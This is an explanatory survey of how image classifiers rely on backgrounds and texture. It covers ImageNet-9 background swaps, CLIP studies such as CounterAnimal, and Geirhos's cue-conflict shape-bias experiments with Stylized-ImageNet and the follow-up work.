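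Researchers still use ObjectNet to test models trained on ImageNet. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, used it to test a method for predicting when a classifier is wrong. Such methods usually treat an answer as reliable if the classifier gives it a high probability. Shin and Kim added a measure of how typical the features the classifier computes from an image are of the category it chose. They tested this on two copies of the same vision transformer that differed only in their final training. One copy's probabilities were a poorer guide to its errors on ordinary images. For that copy, the extra measure raised the chance that a correct answer would rank above a wrong one on ObjectNet by about one percentage point. It made almost no difference for the other copy.

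## Swapped backgrounds: ImageNet-9 and its successors

ImageNet-9 is a set of edited ImageNet photographs, many of which show an object on a background taken from another picture. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues used it in *Noise or Signal* (2020) to measure how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds. Swapping the background leaves the object's pixels unchanged, whereas ObjectNet changed much more than the room in which an object was photographed.

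### How the pictures are made

Xiao and colleagues grouped 370 ImageNet categories into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, and random guessing gives 11% accuracy. The researchers used the GrabCut algorithm to trace the objects inside boxes that ImageNet's annotators had drawn, and removed badly traced test images by hand. They then made seven new versions of the pictures.

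| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black box | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with strips of background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From the same category |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random category |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From the next category on the list |

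The researchers covered the objects with strips of background rather than using a neural network trained to fill holes, because such a network might have learned, for example, to put an insect on a flower. The background-only pictures still reveal a little about the object, since the size of the covered area can be visible. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds scored 23% on these pictures, about twice what guessing would score.

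### The background gap

The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. In both versions the object has rough cut edges, perhaps with traces of its old surroundings, and sits on a background from another photograph. The subtraction cancels most of the accuracy loss caused by this processing, but not all, because a fish pasted onto a road looks stranger than a fish pasted onto different water, and its colours probably match less well. Rough cutting may also make the object harder to recognise, and so make the network rely more on the background in both versions.

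| Network | Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap (points) | Only-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 15.7% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | ImageNet | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 17.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Nine categories only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | 43.6% |

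The two ResNet-50s show why the Mixed-Same control matters. Both lose about 20 points between the original pictures and random backgrounds, so without Mixed-Same they would seem equally dependent on backgrounds. But the ImageNet-trained network loses 14 of those points when the new background comes from the same category, while the other loses only 6. The other network's background gap is therefore more than twice as large.

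Across the networks in the main comparison, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine categories alone. Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons for the difference. Training with finer categories reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same categories had no noticeable effect, so they left the question open.

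Backgrounds alone carry a good deal of information about an image's category. Networks trained only on background pictures scored around 40% to 50%, both on similar test pictures and on the original pictures. Networks trained on ordinary pictures of the nine categories scored 42% to 46% on Only-BG-T, while those trained on ImageNet scored 12% to 21%.

Xiao and colleagues also estimated that a network trained on the original pictures needs the background to classify about 35% of test images. They counted the images it got right in the original and wrong in Mixed-Rand. The true share is probably lower, because this count doesn't use the Mixed-Same control to exclude errors caused by damage from cutting out the objects, and it includes objects that the network might have recognised on a neutral background but not on a misleading one.

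The researchers also searched for misleading backgrounds and found that, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's category. By comparison, the ResNet-50 trained on the nine categories got 24% of Mixed-Rand pictures wrong. The first figure is higher because an object counts if any of the backgrounds misled the network. A few backgrounds were exceptionally effective. The best insect background made the network answer "insect" for 52% of the non-insect objects, while most insect backgrounds did so far less often.

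Networks that did better on ImageNet generally did better on every version of ImageNet-9, including the background-only ones. However, their accuracy rose more slowly on Only-BG-T than on the mixed pictures, and the background gap tended to shrink. The gap was 13.6 points for a network with 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet and 7.8 for one with 80.0%. Better networks thus got more information from backgrounds but were misled by them less. The relationship between ImageNet accuracy and the gap is loose, though. EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 differ by only 0.4 points on ImageNet, but EfficientNet-b0's gap is twice as large.

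### When the background is good evidence

A background gap shows that a network uses the background, but it doesn't show that using it is a mistake. People also use context, and Xiao and colleagues note that context may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted.

The cow and camel example from the first section shows when it is reasonable to use the background. Suppose an animal's shape favours a camel by 9 to 1, but it is standing on grass. If background and category agree in 95% of pictures, grass favours a cow by 19 to 1. Assuming the two cues are independent within each category, the combined odds are 19 to 9 in favour of a cow, so "cow" is the best answer. With a clearer view, the shape might favour a camel by 999 to 1. The combined odds would then be about 53 to 1 for a camel, and the grass should no longer change the answer.

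If cows and camels stand on grass equally often where the classifier will be used, the grass doesn't help tell them apart, and even the unclear animal is probably a camel. Using the background in the same way can therefore be good inference in one place and reliance on a spurious cue in another. A background is legitimate evidence if its link with the category holds where the classifier is used and the classifier gives it no more weight than that link justifies. ImageNet-9 deliberately breaks the link. Since people can recognise the object in most ImageNet pictures, Xiao and colleagues infer that networks rely on backgrounds more than people do.

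### Background swapping as a training method

One remedy is to train on images with swapped backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on Mixed-Rand and another on the original images. The Mixed-Rand network scored 17.3 points higher than the other on Mixed-Rand, but lower on the original images. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with pasted edges.

In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to all of ImageNet. Their program cuts out the labelled object, fills the hole to make an empty background, and pastes the object onto another background at a random position and a varied size. Backgrounds drawn from all categories worked better than backgrounds from the object's own category, though the scenes were less plausible. The method narrowed the gap on ImageNet-9 for all the transformers tested, mostly by raising accuracy on random backgrounds.

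*ForAug* also raised ordinary ImageNet accuracy in most cases, for example from 77.6% to 81.1% for one vision transformer and from 78.3% to 78.8% for a ResNet-50. Two transformers that already had stronger training procedures gained nothing. Unlike the Mixed-Rand experiment, *ForAug* mixes unedited pictures into training, which added 12.5 points in a step-by-step comparison. Training with swapped backgrounds therefore doesn't have to lower accuracy on normal photographs.

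Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, dealt with a harder case, in which every training picture has the misleading background. Their method, AutoBackSwap, has three steps:

1. A small network learns to mark which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contain the object. For one test, a person labelled 287 training pictures in a little over four hours.
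2. An image-filling network completes the background where the object was.
3. The program rotates, resizes and shifts the object, then pastes it onto a randomly chosen background. The classifier trains on the results.

The main test was Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Roder and Schweighofer also trained classifiers without these 240 mismatched images. They report worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background.

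| Training method | Worst group, with exceptions | Worst group, without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO, which gives most weight to the worst group | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Best earlier method using exact object outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | about 93% | 92.2% |

Group DRO and DFR need pictures that break the link between bird and background, so they fail when there are none. AutoBackSwap creates such pictures. Its result on Waterbirds may overstate how well it works, because the test pictures are cut-outs on new backgrounds, much like the ones it produces for training. On computer-generated pictures of vehicles, which avoid this problem, ordinary training reached 9.5% accuracy on the worst group and AutoBackSwap reached 87.2%. On Spawrious, a set of generated pictures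 of dogs in different landscapes, AutoBackSwap beat the other trained classifiers on most measures, but not all.

Both methods are little affected by masks that are too large but do worse when masks are too small. A mask that is too small cuts off part of the object and can leave that part in the background, where it no longer matches the label. Removing the old object evidently matters more than filling the hole with a natural-looking patch. In AutoBackSwap, replacing the filling network with the picture's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. In *ForAug*, filled backgrounds added 25.7 points over pasting objects onto complete photographs, which still showed their own objects.

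The idea has spread beyond everyday photographs: *Bg-Mix* (2026) recombines objects and backgrounds to train networks on electron microscope images.

### Whether CLIP-type models still depend on backgrounds

CLIP models learn from captions, which often mention the setting as well as the object. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP with a ViT-L/14 image encoder scored 91.9% on Mixed-Rand, far above the ResNet-50s' 76%. Cutting out the object and showing it on grey raised the score to 95.2%, so the background lowers this model's accuracy by a few points at most. But the researchers used the correct answer to decide which part of the picture to keep. When a program chose the part without using the correct answer, accuracy fell to 88.6%, below the score on the uncut pictures.

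The training objective also matters. Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (*LeVLJEPA*, 2026) trained smaller image encoders of identical design on the same roughly 92 million captioned images, changing only the objective. CLIP's objective trains the network to give matching images and captions similar features and mismatched ones different features. The team's own objective trains it to predict a caption's features from its image's and vice versa, without using mismatched pairs. The encoder trained this way was more robust to background changes than those trained with CLIP's objective or the closely related one used by SigLIP.

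ImageNet-9 may miss associations that CLIP learns from the web. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore built CounterAnimal from unedited wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal (*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, 2024). For each animal, they compared a background on which CLIP does well with one on which it does badly. A CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

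| Model | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to select the groups | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |

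Wang and colleagues concluded that larger CLIP models and better-filtered data reduce the problem, and that ImageNet-trained models are more robust to these backgrounds. The last conclusion is hard to separate from how they built the test. They kept only animals for which one CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, and used that model to pick the easy and hard groups. This favours models that make different mistakes from CLIP's. Comparisons among other CLIP models are more informative, although those models may share the errors of the model used for selection to different degrees.

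The two groups also contain different photographs of different animals, so the hard ones may be harder for reasons unrelated to the background. Rubinstein and colleagues checked this by cutting out the animals and placing them all on grey. CLIP's drop shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained after the backgrounds were removed. They concluded that the hard photographs are roughly 8 to 10 points harder regardless of background.

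Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, found an even smaller role for backgrounds. They blocked groups of image patches inside CLIP to find which most supported its answer, then checked whether those patches lay on the animal. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but they attributed only 6% to 7% of the errors in either group to the background. By this count, backgrounds account for about one point of the difference in error rate between the groups, whereas cutting the animals out of their backgrounds removed 6.5 points in Rubinstein's test.

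The studies may disagree because they used different CLIP models or because they count errors differently. Agarwal and colleagues classed most errors as confusions between similar species. If a model scores two similar birds almost equally, snow in the background can lead it to choose the wrong one, even though most of the support for that answer still comes from the bird. Their method would not attribute this error to the background, although removing the snow would correct it. The cut-out test is therefore a better measure of how much of the drop is due to backgrounds.

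Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, in which an image generator places objects from 33 ImageNet categories in 20 settings each. CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy was on average 24 points lower than on the original photographs. The comparison had no control using generated pictures in the usual settings, so it is unclear how much of this loss comes from the generator. Within COVAR, making the object smaller cut one larger CLIP model's accuracy from 62% to 33% and raised the share of its errors attributed to background from 16% to 30%. According to the cow and camel calculation, a model should rely more on context when the object is hard to see, but here the context was misleading.

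Results for CLIP on Waterbirds vary too much to support a general conclusion. Roder and Schweighofer measured a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% for a very large CLIP model, while Rubinstein and colleagues reported 83.6% for a smaller one. The category names may be partly responsible, since "waterbird" could reasonably describe any bird on water. On Spawrious, where the categories are dog breeds, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was between 80% and 92%.

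Researchers can also tell a vision-language model which evidence to use. When Roder and Schweighofer told Qwen3-VL to ignore the background in the Waterbirds pictures, it reached 70.6% on the worst group. It did much worse without the instruction.

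## Cue-conflict images: the shape of one object with the texture of another

A cue-conflict image has the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, for example a cat with elephant skin. A classifier's answer indicates which cue influenced it more. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported that people nearly always answer with the shape, while CNNs trained on ImageNet mostly answer with the texture. Their ResNet-50 gave an ordinary picture of a cat a 71% probability of being a tabby. When the same cat had elephant skin, the network's top answer was "Indian elephant", at 64%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

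Many researchers had assumed that CNNs combine edges into parts, such as wheels and windows, and then parts into whole objects. But CNNs did badly on line drawings, which keep an object's shape and remove its texture, and could still recognise pictures whose overall layout was scrambled. Geirhos and colleagues designed the cue-conflict test to determine whether CNNs rely more on shape or texture.

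### Why sketches and silhouettes were not enough

Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region with roughly the same statistics throughout. Fur, skin and a picture full of bottles are all textures by this definition, but a single bottle is not. They define shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

They began with 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories. Five categories are animals (bears, birds, cats, dogs and elephants), five are vehicles (cars, trucks, bicycles, boats and aeroplanes), and the other six are bottles, chairs, clocks, keyboards, knives and ovens. They also collected 48 texture pictures, three per category. They used only pictures that all four networks they planned to test could recognise, so that a later failure could not be due to a bad source picture.

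The simplest way to test whether a network relies on shape is to remove the texture. Geirhos and colleagues did this by filling objects in with black to make silhouettes, and by using an edge detector to make line drawings. People recognised far more of the silhouettes than the networks did, and the difference was even larger for the line drawings. But line drawings have very different image statistics from the photographs the networks were trained on, so a network may fail on them even if it relies on shape in photographs. The researchers therefore wanted images that looked more like photographs and contained both shape and texture cues.

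### Style transfer

The cue-conflict images were made with style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) introduced in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* to render photographs in the style of paintings. The method uses a CNN already trained to recognise objects and needs two source pictures, here a cat and a patch of elephant skin.

1. The program runs the cat picture through the CNN and records how strongly each filter in one of the higher layers responds at each position. This is the content.
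2. It runs the elephant skin through the same CNN and records which filters tend to respond together, in several layers. This is the style.
3. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels little by little until the picture's content is close to the cat's and its style is close to the skin's.

For filters i and j in a layer, the style measure is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

where Fᵢₖ is the response of filter i at position k. If one filter responds to grey and another to fine creases, G is large for elephant skin because the two occur together. Adding up over all positions discards where the creases are, so the style contains little information about the elephant's overall form. The program minimises α × (content error) + β × (style error), and the ratio of α to β determines which source is more visible in the result.

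The separation is imperfect because, as Gatys and colleagues note, there is usually no picture that matches both the content and the style exactly. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) also point out in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that the test pictures are not independent of the kind of model being tested, because the method relies on features from a CNN trained on ImageNet. A texture made to match a CNN's features may be easier for CNNs to recognise than for people.

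Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category and a texture category. In 80 of these, the two categories are the same, as when a bicycle has a bicycle texture. These images have no conflict, so the analysis uses only the other 1,200.

### How people and networks took the test

The study involved 97 people and 48,560 trials in nine experiments, but only ten people saw the cue-conflict images under neutral instructions. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, as in Geirhos's earlier experiments with distorted pictures. A noise pattern followed, and the participant then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The experimenters asked participants to choose the object they saw and told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

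The four networks were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. The researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 categories to the 16 used to test people, so "tabby cat", for example, counted as "cat".

The main score is the shape bias:

shape bias = (answers that match the shape) / (answers that match the shape or the texture)

Suppose a network classifies 100 cue-conflict images, and its answer matches the shape in 12, the texture in 48 and neither in 40. Its shape bias is 12 / (12 + 48), or 20%, because the 40 answers that match neither cue do not count. A ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained had similar results: its answer matched the shape in 11.7% of images and the texture in 48.4%.

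The score is a ratio, so it does not show how often a model recognises either cue. A model that guessed at random among the 16 categories would have a shape bias of about 50%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, noting that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%.

| Observer | Shape bias |
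|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The difference between people and networks is very large, but the differences among the networks are less reliable, because separately trained copies of one network can differ by more than ten percentage points. Hermann and colleagues trained their own AlexNet and measured a shape bias of 28.2%, compared with 42.9% here. Geirhos and colleagues also found a preference for texture in a deeper, a wider and a more compact network, and in a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection.

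### What the human score means

In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told ten other people to ignore the texture and answer with the shape. Their answers were almost the same as those of people given neutral instructions. A third group of ten was told to ignore the shape and answer with the texture, but still chose the shape much of the time. The researchers concluded that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape.

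Hermann and colleagues later analysed the third group's answers and found that these people named the correct texture in only 14.2% of trials, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing. People had recognised nearly all the texture pictures when they saw them alone, but at this speed they could hardly identify the texture in the combined pictures, even when they tried. The score of 95.9% therefore shows that people use the shape in these pictures, but not that they would prefer it over a texture they could recognise equally well. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also object that the texture covers the background as well as the object, and that the icons people clicked on showed outlines, which may have contributed to the observed difference.

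In another control, the researchers avoided style transfer by cutting object silhouettes out of texture pictures, which produced, for example, a flat cat shape filled with elephant skin on a white background. People again answered mostly with the shape, and the networks' texture bias was weaker than before. Geirhos and colleagues considered these pictures harder to interpret because shape and texture are less distinct in them.

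Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, independently ran a similar test on VGG-19 with 40 filled silhouettes, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples. The network gave the texture's category a higher probability than the shape's in 23 pictures and a lower one in 17, a difference small enough to be chance. The difference between kinds of object was much clearer, with the shape's category more probable for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. The network's first answer was the shape in only 5 of the 40 pictures and the texture in only 4, while people in pilot studies could readily name all the shapes.

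Both experiments with filled silhouettes support the main result that people use shape much more than CNNs do. They give less support to the claim that CNNs strongly prefer texture. That preference seems to depend on how the pictures are made and what they show.

### BagNets: recognising objects from small patches

If networks do prefer texture, one reason may be that texture is enough to do reasonably well on ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can classify images without using any large shapes. They modified ResNet-50 to create BagNets, networks in which each final feature depends on only a small square of the image. BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 use squares 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide.

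A BagNet scores how strongly each patch of an image indicates each category, then averages the scores over all the patches, regardless of their position. Five loose wheels would therefore count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle, since the network does not require a frame or a saddle.

BagNet-17 still did as well on ImageNet as AlexNet, the network that made CNNs popular in 2012. The patches that most influenced its answers show why. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They recognised book covers from printed text, and so confused them with T-shirts and websites with writing on them.

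BagNets show that small patches contain enough information to classify most ImageNet pictures, but ordinary CNNs may not use them in the same way, so Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks behave similarly. When they scrambled pictures with a texture-generating program, VGG-16's accuracy (apparently top-five) fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. In another test, they blanked out patches one at a time and then together. When the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, the effect on VGG-16 of blanking them all was close to the sum of the individual effects, as it would be for a BagNet. Deeper networks such as ResNet-50 combined information from distant parts of the picture more than VGG-16 did.

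### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that if texture is enough to classify ImageNet images, a network might learn shape once texture stopped being useful. They made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of the whole dataset in which each image takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting, so its texture is independent of its category.

The method above would have taken too long for more than a million pictures, so they used a faster one from Huang and Belongie (2017), *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. It adjusts the photograph's features so that their mean and variance match those of the painting's features, then produces the picture in one pass. Making the training images with a different method from the cue-conflict images also reduced the risk that a network would do well on the test only by learning the quirks of one method.

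The researchers trained ResNet-50 and the three BagNets on each collection and tested them on both. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the right category is among the network's first five answers.

| Network | Trained on ImageNet, tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized | Trained on Stylized, tested on Stylized | Trained on Stylized, tested on ImageNet |
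|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

BagNet-9 reaches 70% on ImageNet but only 10% on Stylized-ImageNet, even when trained on it. Stylising the images thus removes most of the information in very small patches, but less from larger ones, since BagNet-33 still scores 49%. BagNet-33's patches can contain a beak or the rim of a wheel, so a network could do fairly well on Stylized-ImageNet by using pieces of contour, without recognising whole shapes.

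The ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures scored higher on ordinary photographs (82.6%) than on stylised ones. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that what it had learned carried over well to photographs. However, they started this training from a network already trained on ImageNet, so some of its accuracy on photographs may come from that earlier training.

After training on Stylized-ImageNet, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture was unchanged, so it cannot have caused the original network's texture bias. However, the network may not have become better at recognising shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that suppressing texture can be enough to raise shape bias.

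Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether training on stylised pictures helps with other tasks. They used each trained network as the basis of an object detector for Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with boxes drawn around the objects.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Pascal VOC average precision |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 |
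| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

The researchers attributed the rise from 70.7 to 75.1 to greater use of shape, because the boxes follow the objects' outlines. The second row makes this doubtful, since the network trained only on stylised pictures has a shape bias of 81% but its detector is no better than the ordinary one. Its poorer recognition of photographs may have cancelled out a benefit from shape, or the improvement may have come from the greater variety of pictures in the mixed training. It is also uncertain whether greater use of shape explains the reported gains in robustness to noise and other distortions, because *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) found that some networks with more shape bias were less robust.

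### Whether CNNs find shape harder to learn

CNNs might favour texture because their design makes texture easier to learn than shape. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training new copies of AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures with conflicting cues. One copy was trained to predict the shape labels and another to predict the texture labels of the same pictures. If texture were easier, the copy trained on texture labels should need fewer pictures or less training.

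They used three sets of pictures. The first was the 1,200 cue-conflict images. The second contained Navon figures, which psychologists use to study human vision. Each figure is a large letter made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of Ts. In the third set, the "shape" was an ImageNet category and the "texture" was a type of image damage, such as fog or motion blur.

Both networks could learn to classify by shape in all three sets. The Navon figures allow the fairest comparison, because both tasks use the same letters and a perfect score is possible in each. In the other two sets, one cue may be easier to make out than the other. On the Navon figures, the networks learned shape at least as accurately as texture, and AlexNet also learned it faster and from fewer examples. This rules out the idea that CNNs in general cannot learn large shapes. A BagNet-17, which cannot learn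 them, learned texture better than shape on both the Navon figures and the cue-conflict images. The Navon results do not show that shape and texture are equally easy to learn from ImageNet, because the figures look nothing like photographs.

### How cropping and image changes affect shape bias

Hermann and colleagues then looked for the cause in how networks are trained on ImageNet. Standard training uses a different random crop of a photograph each time, covering 8% to 100% of its area. A small crop from a picture of a dog may contain plenty of fur but no outline, which makes texture the more reliable cue. The researchers compared random cropping with training on the centre of each picture.

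| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Random cropping lowered the shape bias of all four networks by 5 to 9 points. It also raised their accuracy, which explains why it is standard practice. The accuracy gain presumably came from training on more varied pictures.

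Next, the researchers altered the training pictures in ways that resemble normal variation in what people see. They distorted the colours, blurred the pictures and added noise, each with a probability of 50%. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
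| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + changes with a probability of 75% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The two columns of answers show that shape bias rose because the networks recognised shape more often, as well as texture less often. At every step, between 56% and 62% of the answers matched one of the two cues, but a growing share of those matched the shape. The final network's answers matched the shape more than three times as often as the first network's.

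ImageNet accuracy fell by 5.5 points over the whole series. Colour distortion and blur raised the shape bias by 11 points without lowering accuracy. Most of the drop came with the larger crops and the steps after them.

Another comparison in the paper shows that a higher shape bias need not reduce accuracy. SimCLR trains a network without category labels, by teaching it to give similar features to differently altered versions of one picture. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% after ordinary training with labels. When Hermann and colleagues trained a network with labels on pictures altered in SimCLR's way, its shape bias was 40.4%, so the altered pictures, rather than the absence of labels, seem to explain SimCLR's higher score. The network trained with labels on altered pictures had an ImageNet accuracy of 76.3%, slightly above the 75.8% of the ordinary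 one.

The training task itself had some effect on shape bias. A ResNet-50 trained to tell which way up a picture was had a shape bias of 32.3%, perhaps because many textures look the same in any orientation. Training the network instead to match altered copies of a single photograph, which also needs no labels, lowered the shape bias to 14.4%.

### Shape information inside the network

A network that classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant may still have detected the cat's shape. To test this, Hermann and colleagues froze AlexNet and ResNet-50 after ImageNet training. They trained a simple classifier to predict either the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image from the activity of one hidden layer. Random guessing would give 6.25% accuracy.

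The classifier could identify the shape in 77.9% of images and the texture in 65.6% from AlexNet's convolutional layers. It could identify the shape in 66.2% and the texture in 80.9% from the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. Accuracy for shape declined in the following layers, which turn features into an answer. So these networks extract a good deal of shape information but make limited use of it. Retraining the last layer of a network on ObjectNet pointed to the same conclusion.

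Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how many of a network's units respond to each cue. They compared the network's responses to pairs of pictures with the same shape and different textures, and to pairs with the same texture and different shapes. A unit that responds to shape should have similar activity for both pictures in a same-shape pair. The estimates below are for the last stage of each network, which has 2,048 units. The units not listed belong to neither group.

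| Network and training | Shape units | Texture units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 |
| ResNet-50, both, then ImageNet again | 376 | 640 |
| BagNet-9, ImageNet | 276 | 841 |

The exact numbers may not be reliable, since BagNet-9 cannot detect any shape wider than 9 pixels, yet the method assigns it 276 shape units. Two pictures with the same shape also share many short edges, and the method probably counts units that respond to these edges as shape units. The differences between the rows are more informative than the totals. Training on Stylized-ImageNet added 187 shape units to ResNet-50, and nearly all of the change was in the last two of its five stages.

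The third row shows the network that made the best detector on Pascal VOC. It has only 27 more shape units than the ordinary ResNet-50, which is further reason to doubt that its better detection came from a large shift towards shape.

### Training one architecture to prefer either cue

Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, showed most directly that training can push a network toward either shape or texture. They combined randomly chosen pairs of ImageNet pictures, to make for instance a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon, and added the results to the ordinary training photographs. They then trained two networks with the same architecture on the same pictures, changing only the labels. The network that learned to call this picture a chimpanzee came to rely more on shape, and the one that learned to call it a lemon came to rely more on texture.

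The shape-trained network did well on obelisks and badly on fur coats, while the texture-trained one did well on brain coral and badly on trolleybuses, whose texture can vary with the advertisements on their sides. A third network, trained on both labels at once with a weight of 80% on shape and 20% on texture, gave the best results on ordinary photographs. For ResNet-152, this training raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.6% to 79.8%, compared with 79.1% for a network trained for twice as long on the original photographs.

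Texture is part of the object, unlike the road behind a car, so a classifier that relies on it is not necessarily using a spurious cue. A classifier that used only shape would have trouble telling a lemon from an orange, because the skin is one of the best ways to distinguish them. Preferring texture in a cue-conflict image is not an error in itself, since the image has no correct answer. The preference becomes a problem when a classifier has to recognise objects whose surfaces vary or are hard to see.

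More recent work has raised the shape bias to nearly the human level. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, changed the training pictures over time to imitate the development of human eyesight from birth to age 25. The pictures start out blurred, with weak colours and low contrast, and gradually become clear. A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34%. The version with the strongest changes reached 90%. A milder version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, at 65.0% against 63.0%. An intermediate version reached 83% but lost about 4 points of accuracy.

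Lu and colleagues tested the three kinds of change separately in the intermediate version of the training, and contrast had the largest effect. Changing contrast alone produced a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone. The same changes had a smaller effect when the pictures were in random order. The intermediate version also raised the shape bias of all eight other architectures they tested, which included CNNs and vision transformers.

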